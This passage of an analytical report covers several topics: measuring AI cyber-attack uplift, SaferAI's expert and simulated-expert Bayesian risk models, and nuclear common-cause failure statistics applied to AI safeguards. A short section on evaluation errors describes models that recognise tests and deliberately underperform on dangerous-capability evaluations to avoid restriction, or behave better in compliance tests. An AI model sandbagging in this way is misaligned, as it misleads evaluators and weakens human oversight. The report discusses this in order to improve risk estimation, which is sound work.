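It is impossible to tell from the average curve alone how much of the decline comes from mixed difficulty and how much from agents becoming steadier, but the practical result for a risk modeller is similar in both cases. If an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks, METR's usual slope and Ord's revised curve both predict that it will complete about 35% of eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give 25%, so squaring the success rate, as if the second four hours were an independent step,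 would understate what the agent can do.

The two curves agree near the middle, where METR has the most useful data, but differ on very short tasks. The 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth as long as on METR's curve, and Ord concedes that the data do not show which is right. A modeller should therefore not use either curve to infer a 99% success rate for a short attack step. Testing that step directly would take many attempts, but the result wouldn't depend on which curve is chosen.

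### Errors that affect every test

Testing a model on the whole chain avoids mistakes in combining the results from single steps. It does not correct for faults in the tests that make the model look weaker than it is, because the same faults can lower its score on the whole chain too.

Tests with small token budgets can underestimate what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. On several benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks. Testers who keep the old budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

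AISI's narrower cyber tests show how a token limit can lower a step estimate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but an attacker has no reason to respect the limit. Step estimates based on benchmarks such as Cybench and BountyBench can also be too low if the scores come from tight token budgets.

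People can also be poor at getting a model to do all it can. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although several tasks depended on what things looked like. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. Some tests instead overestimate what models can do. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version told them whether each answer was right. This feedback helped most on a set of expert exam questions and a software benchmark. Many real tasks don't provide such feedback, so the scores could overstate how well models would do on them.

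Tests can also mislead because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A simulated network without users or defenders gives it many clues. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly, for example because high scores would lead its developer to restrict it. In a test of whether it follows rules, it might behave better than in ordinary use. Either behaviour makes the risk look lower than it is, and can do so at every step.

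Suppose a model can complete each of five steps 90% of the time, so that outside tests it completes the whole chain 59% of the time. Suppose also that it recognises half of all tests, and that when it does, it succeeds at each step only 50% of the time. Testing the steps separately would give a success rate of 70% for each, and multiplying these gives 17% for the chain. Testing the whole chain would give a closer but still far too low estimate of 31%, the average of 59% in runs where the model doesn't recognise the test and 3% in runs where it does.

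Testers could get evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation by training a copy to succeed at the task and seeing whether its scores jump, or by comparing results from more and less realistic versions of the same test. If scores differ between the versions, the tests are unreliable, but matching scores don't show that the tests are reliable, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

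## Expert estimates in nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack

Somebody has to judge what a score from a benchmark or cyber range means for real attackers and companies before a risk model can use it. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, attempted this in December 2025, when Murray and colleagues published nine step-by-step models of cyber attack. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack, first without AI and then with increasingly capable AI systems. Nine human experts estimated how much AI would help for one model, and a language model simulated the experts for the other eight.

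### Choosing the scenarios

The team described each attack by its attacker, target and method. They classified attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Four cybersecurity experts then helped the team cut the hundreds of combinations to nine. The team favoured familiar kinds of attack and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks where they expected AI to make almost no difference.

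| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing, then changing the bank details on a real invoice |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Getting in with bought passwords, then threatening to publish data |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
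| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small businesses | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large companies | Ransomware |
| A leading state's hackers | A regional electricity supplier | Sabotage |
| A leading state's hackers | A major electricity supplier | Sabotage |
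| A leading state's top cyber unit | An aerospace and weapons contractor | Theft of designs |

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage. This proportion can't be generalized to all cyber attacks, because the team had already excluded attacks where they expected AI to be of no use.

### The small-business ransomware model

The attackers in this model are a group of about ten people who carry out attacks for a larger ransomware operation and can adapt its tools. Their targets have 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and basic security. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000. The model calculates yearly damage with the same four-factor formula as the first ransomware example.

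The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", or objectives. Murray and colleagues kept a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. For the ransomware model, the experts discussed getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines, encrypting the files and getting paid.

The team considered drawing a detailed attack tree for one typical network but decided against it because no single network represents a whole class of companies, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers. Asking about broad tactics instead avoids these problems but makes each question harder to answer. For example, an attacker may have to spread from one machine to another five times, and the expert gives one probability for all five moves. If each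 move succeeds 90% of the time, that probability is 59% if the moves are independent, but close to 90% if a method that works once nearly always works again. The expert has to judge how far the moves depend on each other, and her answer doesn't show what she assumed.

Some of the models assign a 100% chance of success to researching the target and acquiring tools, since no attack begins without this preparation. But better preparation makes several later steps more likely to succeed, so it is a common cause. The models have no variable for its quality and rely on the experts remembering to raise their estimates for every later step it affects.

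### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To link these steps to AI, the team reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of security puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. Its tasks have no difficulty ranking, so the team had a language model rank them in four ways, combined the rankings, and had an expert check a sample.

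They then tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks and asked the experts questions of this form: if an AI system can solve every task up to this one, how likely is this group to get into this company's network? The experts answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty. A modeller can later use a new AI system's score to look up the matching probabilities without consulting the experts again.

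This assumes that AI systems solve tasks in order of difficulty, which they don't. In the BountyBench results that the team used as the state of the art, an OpenAI system had found five of the flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking. These positions add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and think it probably understated the abilities of the best systems of the time, because the public results were out of date. Any mistake in this procedure affects every factor tied to BountyBench at once, which makes it a shared estimation error.

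Several of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the team extrapolated from technical skill. Some experts objected to the same kind of extrapolation when asked how much coding skill would help a group negotiate a ransom. One argument was that abilities used to rise together as AI systems improved, but newer training methods can produce a system that is much better at technical work and hardly better at writing.

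### Nine experts, fifty questions

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten factors, and each expert answered a question about each factor at five difficulty levels, making 50 questions in total. For each question, they gave a best guess, a range and their reasons. They first answered alone, then discussed the answers in an online session led by superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), and then answered again. According to SaferAI, the whole exercise cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks.

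To save effort, the team did not ask experts about any step whose probability without AI was already 85% or more. AI could raise the probability of such a step by at most 18% in relative terms. But if an attack had three such steps, AI could raise the probability of the whole attack by up to 63%, an increase the experts were never asked to consider.

In discussion, the experts raised considerations that no benchmark measures. Some doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because the hardest part is being accepted by an established operation. One such operation, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a partner by using old published code. At the encryption step, some put the chance of success with the strongest AI near 100%, because attackers who had got that far would know the network well. These experts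 were carefully conditioning on all the earlier steps, which was more than the instructions asked for.

An expert also pointed out that eight sellers account for 80% of the listings of stolen network access, and that ransomware is probably just as concentrated. It therefore matters whether the experts average over groups or over attacks. Suppose ten groups out of a hundred launch 80% of the attacks and succeed 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average group succeeds 22% of the time, but the average attack succeeds 36% of the time. The damage formula needs the average per attack to give the right total, but an expert who pictures a typical group will give the average per group.

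Since nobody knows the right answers, Murray and colleagues could only check whether the experts were consistent. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average ought to give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five difficulty levels. The team acknowledge that this kind of check would not reveal a mistake that all nine experts made.

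The figures for attacks without AI were checked less thoroughly. One specialist reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the corrections. The team worries that a reviewer who starts from a finished model will tend to stay close to its numbers. The evidence behind those numbers is also limited, because attackers rarely describe their failures and companies can report only the attacks they notice.

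### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions while role-playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked all the answers for implausible values. To test the method, the team also used it on the small-business ransomware model and compared its results with the human panel's.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the humans', within 6% on average and never more than 15% apart. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When the team combined the factors, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

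If the simulated experts' estimates of two quantities are each 70% lower than the human experts', the product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure, before accounting for the probabilities. An analyst who compared only the probabilities of the attack steps would conclude that the language model was a good substitute for the panel. The close match on probabilities is also less impressive than it seems, because probabilities can't exceed one, while the quantities have no fixed upper limit.

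A few high answers may account for part of the gap. More than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean of the human results. For example, if eight experts expect damage to rise by $10 million and a ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, twelve times what eight of the nine expect.

For the AI of 2025, the team also set the two models at Cybench tasks of different difficulty, because the panel had rated fewer tasks. The fastest people solved the human-based model's task in 11 minutes and the simulated model's task in 43 minutes. At the highest level, both groups rated the same tasks and the humans' total was again much higher, so the mismatch can't fully explain the gap.

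Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be systematically too low. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the totals are lower than nine people's guesses. Other results do give reason to distrust the totals. The simulated experts sometimes expected less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though by definition it could also solve all the easier ones.

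In two models, ransomware against large companies and the theft of weapons designs, state-of-the-art AI even appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But the team found a second cause in the way the software turns answers into a curve. For quantities it uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

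Suppose an attack without AI most likely costs $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $20 million and a mean of $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at $2 million but gives a narrower range of $1 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.2 million. The expected damage more than halves, although the expert thinks the typical attack costs the same as before. The team advise against using the models' numbers for decisions.

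### Which links the models include

Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. The benchmark score is at the top, with arrows to the factors below, and each run of the Monte Carlo simulation starts from that score.

The networks handle dependence in three places. First, the experts condition each step only on the previous one, which is the shortcut that fails in the two-coin example. In practice, the resulting error may be limited if experts imagine the whole attack so far, as some did at the encryption step.

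The benchmark score is the second link. A better AI system leads to higher probabilities at several steps at once, so the models include AI ability as a common cause. They have no similar variable for how well a company defends itself or how skilled an attacking group is, although both vary a great deal and affect nearly every step.

The third link is less obvious and rather neat. In each run the computer picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps an 80% chance and another gives each 40%. Using one expert at a time, the average chance of a complete attack is

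½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.4⁵ = 0.169

If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, the result would be 0.6⁵, or 0.078. Experts who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, and keeping each expert's answers together preserves this pattern.

But it does so only for differences between experts. Suppose a single expert can't decide whether AI will help a lot, giving attackers an 80% chance of success at every step, or only a little, giving them 40%. She gives a range of 40% to 80% for each of the five steps. The computer draws the five values separately, as if they were unrelated, even though they all depend on how useful AI is to attackers. The average therefore comes to 0.078 again, less than half the 0.169 she would get by averaging her two scenarios.

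Beyond these links, SaferAI's modellers treat the factors as independent, which they describe as a limiting assumption. For the quantities, it is unclear even whether the resulting error makes the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a year brings either 100 or 300 successful attacks, and each costs either $1 million or $3 million, with both options equally likely in each case. If the two are independent, the expected damage is $400 million. If costly attacks attract more attackers because they also pay better, it could be as high as $500 million. If a wave of attacks makes companies improve their backups, so that each attack costs less, it could be as low as $300 million.

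### Should experts just estimate the total?

In an online discussion in 2026, a critic argued that SaferAI would get better answers by describing an AI system to the experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. He accepted that experts should explain their reasoning, with models if they liked, but he objected to a fixed structure that leaves out the most important factors. Many more people will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if they lose enough money. Attackers use up the easiest targets first, governments may step in, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Any of these could change the total damage by more than a mistake in one step of the model would.

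SaferAI's modellers had found it easier to get experts to agree on narrow questions than on broad ones. The critic replied that if experts agree on every step but would still disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The modellers' choice of structure would then hide that disagreement without settling it.

One of the modellers answered that experts may disagree about a total because they are picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions at least ensure that everybody estimates the same thing. Experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to reason about, and the textbook evidence on splitting estimates into parts, though old, also supported using them. A total alone would also not show where the risk comes from or which defence would reduce it most. He conceded that the models are static, that relying on two benchmarks is probably their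 main weakness, and that nobody had tested whether the gain from narrower questions remains after the estimates are multiplied together.

The critic has the stronger argument about structure, because checking the steps can't reveal that a force such as rising profits is missing from the formula. SaferAI's own results also suggest that he was right to focus on profits and defences. The human and simulated experts differed most over quantities that these would change, such as the number of groups and the damage per attack.

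However, his remedy is no better supported than the method he criticises. An expert who gives a total may have considered defenders' reactions or forgotten them, and we can't tell which from the number alone. People also did badly when they judged the chance of three spinners directly. SaferAI could settle part of the question by asking the same experts for both a total and the step-by-step estimates, with the total first so that the tree doesn't influence it. This would add a handful of questions to the existing fifty. A large gap would show that the experts were using something the tree lacks, or that they combine probabilities badly in their heads, and their written reasons might show which. The modeller said that SaferAI would like to do this and use the totals to calibrate the detailed models, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

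### Adding the missing links

A modeller can represent a common cause by adding it to the network as a shared parent, a variable with arrows to every step it affects. This fixes the staffing problem in the first ransomware example, but it requires more estimates. Six steps at five difficulty levels need 30 estimates. With two kinds of company they need 60, plus an estimate of the share of companies that are weak.

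A copula is easier to draw but harder to fill in. It is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. In the most common kind, the computer generates a set of correlated random numbers, converts each to a percentile, and reads off the value of the matching factor at that percentile. A high number of attackers will then tend to come with high damage per attack. The modeller has to supply a correlation for every pair of factors, or 45 for the ransomware model. SaferAI has not used copulas because its modeller feared that poor guesses at these correlations would do more harm than leaving them out.

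Jackson and colleagues report the same worry from their workshop and conclude that it favours models with few parameters. Still, setting all 45 correlations to zero is also a guess, and a modeller doesn't need 45 separate numbers to find out whether it matters. She can give every pair the same correlation, ρ, and try several values. For n factors with lognormal distributions of equal width, correlation multiplies the mean of the product by

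exp(½ n(n − 1) ρσ²)

This is the earlier formula for components that share one uncertain rate, with ρ in place of perfect correlation. If three quantities each have a 95th percentile three times their median, a correlation of 0.5 roughly doubles the expected damage. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the same correlation multiplies the expected damage by about 19. The effect on SaferAI's models would probably be smaller, because their curves have upper limits. But the calculation shows that a modeller can ignore correlation only when the ranges are narrow. The experts gave wider ranges for more capable AI, so the independence assumption is weakest for those forecasts, which also matter most.

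A copula between the factors links the experts' uncertainties, so it would help the expert who couldn't decide how useful AI is. It would not help if she were certain of five average rates but had overlooked that the same companies fail at every step, because there would be no uncertainty to link. Only a better conditional estimate or a shared parent node would correct that mistake.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a different kind of model, a Bayesian network that represents conditions rather than the steps of a single attack. Together, these conditions determine whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network represents defences separately, which addresses one of the critic's complaints.

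In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI and some of whom designed the rival network, list that network's weaknesses. A two-valued variable with three two-valued parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten such parents needs 1,024. Arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show attacks provoking better defences that in turn discourage attacks. A modeller can represent this by repeating the network for each month and letting one month's attacks affect the next month's defences, but every added month brings more numbers to estimate. The critic's strongest point, that attackers and defenders respond to one another, therefore remains hard to model with either approach.

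### Testing the models without waiting for a catastrophe

One of the workshop's proposals was sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an input changes. An error in an input matters less if the result barely changes with it. But SaferAI multiplies its main factors together, so halving any one of them halves the total. It is more useful to compare how uncertain the factors are. Murray and colleagues found that all four contributed to the overall uncertainty to a similar extent, so better evidence on the chance of success alone would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

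Another proposal uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI raises the number of groups by a factor of 1.5, attempts by 2, the chance of success by 1.2 and the damage per attack by 1.1. Their shares of the total increase are then 29%, 50%, 13% and 7%. A modeller can repeat the calculation with different experts' answers to check whether attempts always have the largest share.

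A stable order of the factors gives some reassurance to a company choosing between defences, but not about the size of the risk, because every estimate could be ten times too low without changing the order. The order also varies by attack. The factor that contributed most to the increase in risk in one of SaferAI's nine models often contributed little in another.

Jackson and colleagues favour ensembles, in which several teams build different models and compare them. They think agreement on which defence works best is more useful than agreement on a dollar figure. They cite weather forecasters, who combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record, so nobody can weight them this way. Agreement between them is also weak evidence if they share experts, benchmarks or a language model, because they could then share the same errors. Participants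 had a related concern about simulated experts, since a language model would be estimating how dangerous language models are.

Participants also suggested comparing the result of a controlled trial with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. Once the modeller has adjusted the estimate to fit the trial, agreement between the two is no longer evidence. Such a comparison can reveal large errors. The planners of the virus laboratory trial had written down expected success rates that turned out to be far too high. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a trial, and that a trial measures only existing AI systems, whereas the models are meant to forecast the effects of later ones.

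In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe it as "validated through extensive application" to cyber attacks. Applying the method nine times shows that people can carry it out, but not that its answers are right. When SaferAI presented the models online in 2026, it had not yet compared them with incident data, and it called that comparison an essential next step.

Backtesting is the most practical place to start. It means running a model on past years and comparing its output with what happened. Modellers can already do this for the estimates of attacks without AI. If the estimated number of groups, attempts, success rate and damage are right, their product should match the yearly losses of small businesses to this kind of ransomware. The test is informative only if the modeller did not use those same losses to set the factors. A mismatch would reveal an error somewhere in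 the chain, which could be a missing step that checks of individual steps can't detect.

But Jackson and colleagues warn that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. Public lists of software flaws also don't usually record whether an attacker used AI, even when other sources confirm it. The test will therefore get harder as criminals adopt AI in ways that victims can't see. Attacks that AI made possible will enter the records as ordinary ones, which will raise the supposed baseline and make the estimated uplift too small.

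## Common-cause failures counted in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have for decades recorded cases in which safety equipment failed together, and analysts use these records to quantify the risk from common causes. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 shows why they need such estimates. According to the NRC, a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables. The fire spread along the cables and damaged the room they ran through, below the control room. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of a second.

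The first reactor had two sets of safety equipment, each meant to back up the other, and the fire damaged control cables for both. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, panel lights gave false readings while circuits in both sets failed. The operators lowered the pressure in the reactor so they could cool it with a makeshift arrangement using a condensate booster pump. Testing the emergency pumps one at a time would not have revealed the weakness, which was in the route of the cables.

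In 1980 the NRC adopted rules requiring plants to separate the cables of a main safety system from those of its backup, or to insulate them heavily. About two decades later its inspectors found that many reactors still did not comply, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. An analyst who assumed a plant's cables were separated because the rules required it could therefore have been wrong.

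### What analysts draw and what they leave to statistics

An analyst who knows that both sets of cables run through one room can add a fire in that room to the fault tree as an event that disables both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends including specific mechanisms like this in the tree wherever possible. At the Surry plant in Virginia, for example, analysts found that steam could stop all three lines of pumps in a backup water supply, and they gave it its own term in the tree.

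A statistical term covers shared causes that analysts have not modeled explicitly. It applies to groups of similar components, which analysts choose based on what the components have in common.

| What two pumps share | How both could fail | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | One power supply feeds both | Drawn in the tree |
| Location | A fire reaches both | Drawn, if the analyst has thought of it |
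| Design | A flaw that tests don't reveal stops both in a real emergency | Statistical term |
| Maintenance | Every crew follows the same faulty procedure | Statistical term |
| Environment | Humid air corrodes the controls of both | Statistical term |

Two components often fail together only if they share both a hazard and a weakness to it. Suppose a maintenance crew leaves the seal on a pump's control cabinet loose, and months later a steam leak fills the room with moisture. The pump fails, but a second, identical pump fails with it only if it is in the same room and its cabinet is also badly sealed. Engineers can prevent the joint failure either by checking the seals or by putting the pumps in different rooms.

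Analysts must also keep track of which causes are in the tree, so that they don't count a cause twice when it also appears in the records behind the statistical term, or miss one that appears in neither. They normally leave out the statistical term for components of completely different types, though the IAEA warns that different machines can contain identical parts. Leaving it out would be even riskier for software, since separately written programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

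### The beta factor

Karl Fleming proposed the simplest statistical term in the 1970s. Let Q be the chance that a component fails when needed, and let β be the share of its failures that strike its twin too. A shared cause then disables both components with probability βQ, and each fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q. The pair fails if a shared cause strikes or if both components happen to fail by themselves:

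P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each component fails once in a hundred demands and β is 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108

Multiplying the two failure rates would have given 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of eleven. Shared causes account for a tenth of each component's failures but more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both fail.

The formula also changes which improvements are worth making. If the components were independent, halving Q would cut the pair's failure rate to a quarter. With β at 0.1, it only halves the rate, and halving β helps almost as much. Adding a third identical component barely helps, because the model assumes that the shared cause disables all three. The rate falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas it would be 0.000001 if the three components were independent.

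For rare failures, β nearly equals k, the measure of error consistency that Goel and colleagues use to compare language models. The pair in the example has a k of 0.099. A small β can matter greatly when the components are very reliable. The failure rates in Knight and Leveson's experiment imply that, on average, between 2% and 6% of one program's failures were shared by any given other program. This overlap made voting far less reliable than independence would predict.

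### Groups of three or more

Fleming's beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, but a cause may disable only two pumps out of three, or two out of ten. In simulations reported in *Estimation techniques for common cause failure events*, the model sometimes overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a plant's records of groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 of the events, two failed together in 3, and all three failed together in 2. The alpha-factor model uses these shares, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, as its parameters.

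The multiple-Greek-letter model starts from a single pump instead. The 100 events include 107 pump failures (95 + 6 + 6), and in 12 of them at least one other pump failed too, so β is 12/107, or 0.11. In six of those 12 the third pump failed as well, so a second parameter, γ, is 0.5. If each pump fails once in a hundred demands, a shared cause disables all three with probability

βγQ = 0.11 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00056

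This is the chain rule again, with each Greek letter as a conditional probability. The alpha factors give the same answer because they come from the same counts. Using β alone would give 0.0011, twice as high.

The simpler beta-factor model can also underestimate the failure rate. If the plant needs two working pumps, any two failures stop the system. The model treats the 12 shared pump failures as four events in which all three pumps failed, but there were five shared events. It puts the system's failure rate at 0.0014 instead of the correct 0.0016. The gap grows in large groups of components where a few failures are enough to make the system fail. The IAEA gives the control rods of some reactors as an example.

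### What the records contain

Joint failures are so rare that one plant, and often even one country, cannot estimate these parameters from its own experience. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that nine countries now share through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Those countries operate 202 reactors, almost half of the world's total. In the table, a group-year is one group of similar components observed for one year. The last column is the number of group-years divided by the number of complete failures.

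| Component | Events with a shared cause | Complete failures of the group | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 840 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 200 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 16,997 | 4,200 |
| Digital control equipment | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,200 |

Diesel generators failed completely about twenty times as often as heat exchangers, so a parameter for one type of component is a poor guide to another. Complete failures came most often from how people designed or operated the equipment, and less often from faulty manufacture. Staff actions and inadequate procedures caused about 77% of the 142 events that pointed to a weak safety culture. A plant usually has one procedure for all the pumps in a group, and the same people often carry it out on every pump.

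*OECD/NEA International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, another review of these records, reports that an event is much less likely to disable a whole group of redundant components when the group is large, although even high redundancy does not rule this out.

The United States has its own database, which Idaho National Laboratory runs for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha factor of 0.0107 for failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps. This means that about 11 of every 1,000 failure events disable both pumps, which corresponds to a β of about 0.02. In 1992, the IAEA suggested a β of 0.1 as a cautious default for components with little data, and about 0.2 as a reasonable worst case.

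How likely a failure is to be shared also depends on its cause. When Ma and colleagues count only failures with environmental causes, such as heat or debris, the alpha factor for the same pumps rises to 0.0347. An operator who finds that one pump failed because of debris therefore has more reason than usual to inspect the other.

The American estimates are becoming harder to update because the plants have improved. The database gained 164 common-cause events in the five years to 2001 but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020, and two of those 13 were complete failures. Analysts already combine 15 years of data for each estimate, and Ma and colleagues think they may need a new method.

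### Deciding what counts

These counts depend a good deal on judgement. In 1,757 of the OECD database's 2,197 events (80%), at most one component had failed completely, and the other components were only degraded or showed early signs of the same fault. Someone has to decide whether a worn pump would have started in an emergency, and whether two failures a week apart count as simultaneous.

Suppose 100 failure events include two in which both pumps clearly failed and four in which one failed and the other was badly worn. The alpha factor is 0.02 if an analyst counts the worn pumps as working and 0.06 if she counts them as failed. In practice, she gives each doubtful event a probability of having been a joint failure and adds up the probabilities. This records her uncertainty, but the probabilities still depend on her judgement.

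Applying another plant's history takes more judgement. An analyst reads each old report and asks whether the same thing could happen at her plant, given its layout, crews and defences. The IAEA calls this "clearly very subjective", but recommends it because analysts learn how joint failures happen.

One of the sources that the guide recommends also biases the result, because it describes every multiple failure but not the single ones. An analyst can discard a multiple failure that her plant's defences would have prevented, but she cannot identify a single failure elsewhere that would have spread at her plant, so her corrections can only lower the estimate.

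### Ten teams, one system

In the 1980s the Joint Research Centre of the European Communities tested how much these choices matter. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analysed the same system, the auxiliary feedwater supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, and compared their results. According to the IAEA, the exercise showed that the choice of statistical model hardly matters if analysts use a consistent set of data. A Scandinavian exercise at about the same time led to the same conclusion.

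Teams can still get very different figures by treating the data differently. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a report on one contractor's part in the exercise, warns of two kinds of error in applying data from one system to another with a different number of redundant components. Both produce extremely pessimistic results.

Suppose records from plants with two pumps give a β of 0.1, and an analyst applies it to a plant with four pumps that each fail once in 100 demands. If she assumes that a shared cause always disables all four, the system fails about once in 1,000 demands. If only half of the causes that disable two pumps also disable a third, and half of those disable the fourth, it fails about once in 4,000.

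*Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis*, a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, SKI, describes a later benchmark by Nordic and German analysts, which also found that how analysts interpreted the data mattered significantly. These exercises suggest that a more elaborate formula for dependence would achieve little in AI risk models unless analysts agree on which events to count. Such exercises also measure only whether analysts agree, not whether they are right.

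### Could anyone estimate a beta for AI?

To estimate β for two AI safeguards, an analyst needs a set of comparable systems, a count of how often they faced a harmful request, and a record of when one safeguard failed and when both did. A list of serious incidents contains the joint failures but leaves out most of the single ones, so the analyst can't calculate from it alone what share of failures is joint.

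A developer can get all three from automated tests of safeguards. Suppose she sends 10,000 harmful requests to a model trained to refuse them, and it answers 100. She then runs a separate filter on those 100 answers, and it misses ten. About 10% of the model's failures therefore get past the filter too, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. The precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of requests. If the model answered only one harmful request in 10,000, she would need a million requests to collect 100 failures, which is feasible for software but not for starting a diesel generator.

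Choosing requests that resemble real attacks is harder. One of the IAEA's examples is a component that passed its tests but failed in a real emergency because the tests had not reproduced the real conditions. The problem is worse for AI safeguards because attackers look for requests that defeat every safeguard at once. Their requests could therefore produce a much higher share of joint failures than a test set of older attacks.

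Developers also replace their models far more often than power companies replace their pumps. An analyst who pools 15 years of pump failures can assume that the pumps stayed roughly the same, but a language model may be out of use before anyone has recorded many joint failures. Pooling results from several generations or companies would give more data, but the analyst would have to assume that all the models share one β. That assumption fails even among nuclear components. When Ma and colleagues estimated starting values separately for each type of component, the values for the strainers that keep debris out of pumps were two to three times higher than the average for all types, while the values for pumps were 40% to 70% lower.

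The closest thing to AI in the nuclear records is digital control equipment, which has ten events in 59 group-years. Half of these events were complete failures, compared with 8% across all components, but ten events are too few to show that digital systems are generally worse. Chatri and colleagues plan to use them for qualitative lessons.

Ma and colleagues also separate two digital problems that an AI modeller could easily confuse. If the failure of one control system disables several pumps, the analyst should draw that link in the tree. If two redundant programs fail because they contain the same fault, a statistical term is more suitable. Likewise, a modeller can draw an outage that switches off two filters at once. But if two filters miss the same requests because they learned from similar data, there is no broken part to draw, and the modeller has to measure how often both miss the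 same request.

The experiments described earlier produced joint results for AI safeguards and attack steps in tests, not in operation. Such data can show that dependence exists and roughly how strong it is under test conditions. To estimate the dependence in a cyber attack, a modeller would need similar records from real companies. Security firms hired to break into clients' networks could provide some, if they tried every step at every client and recorded each result.

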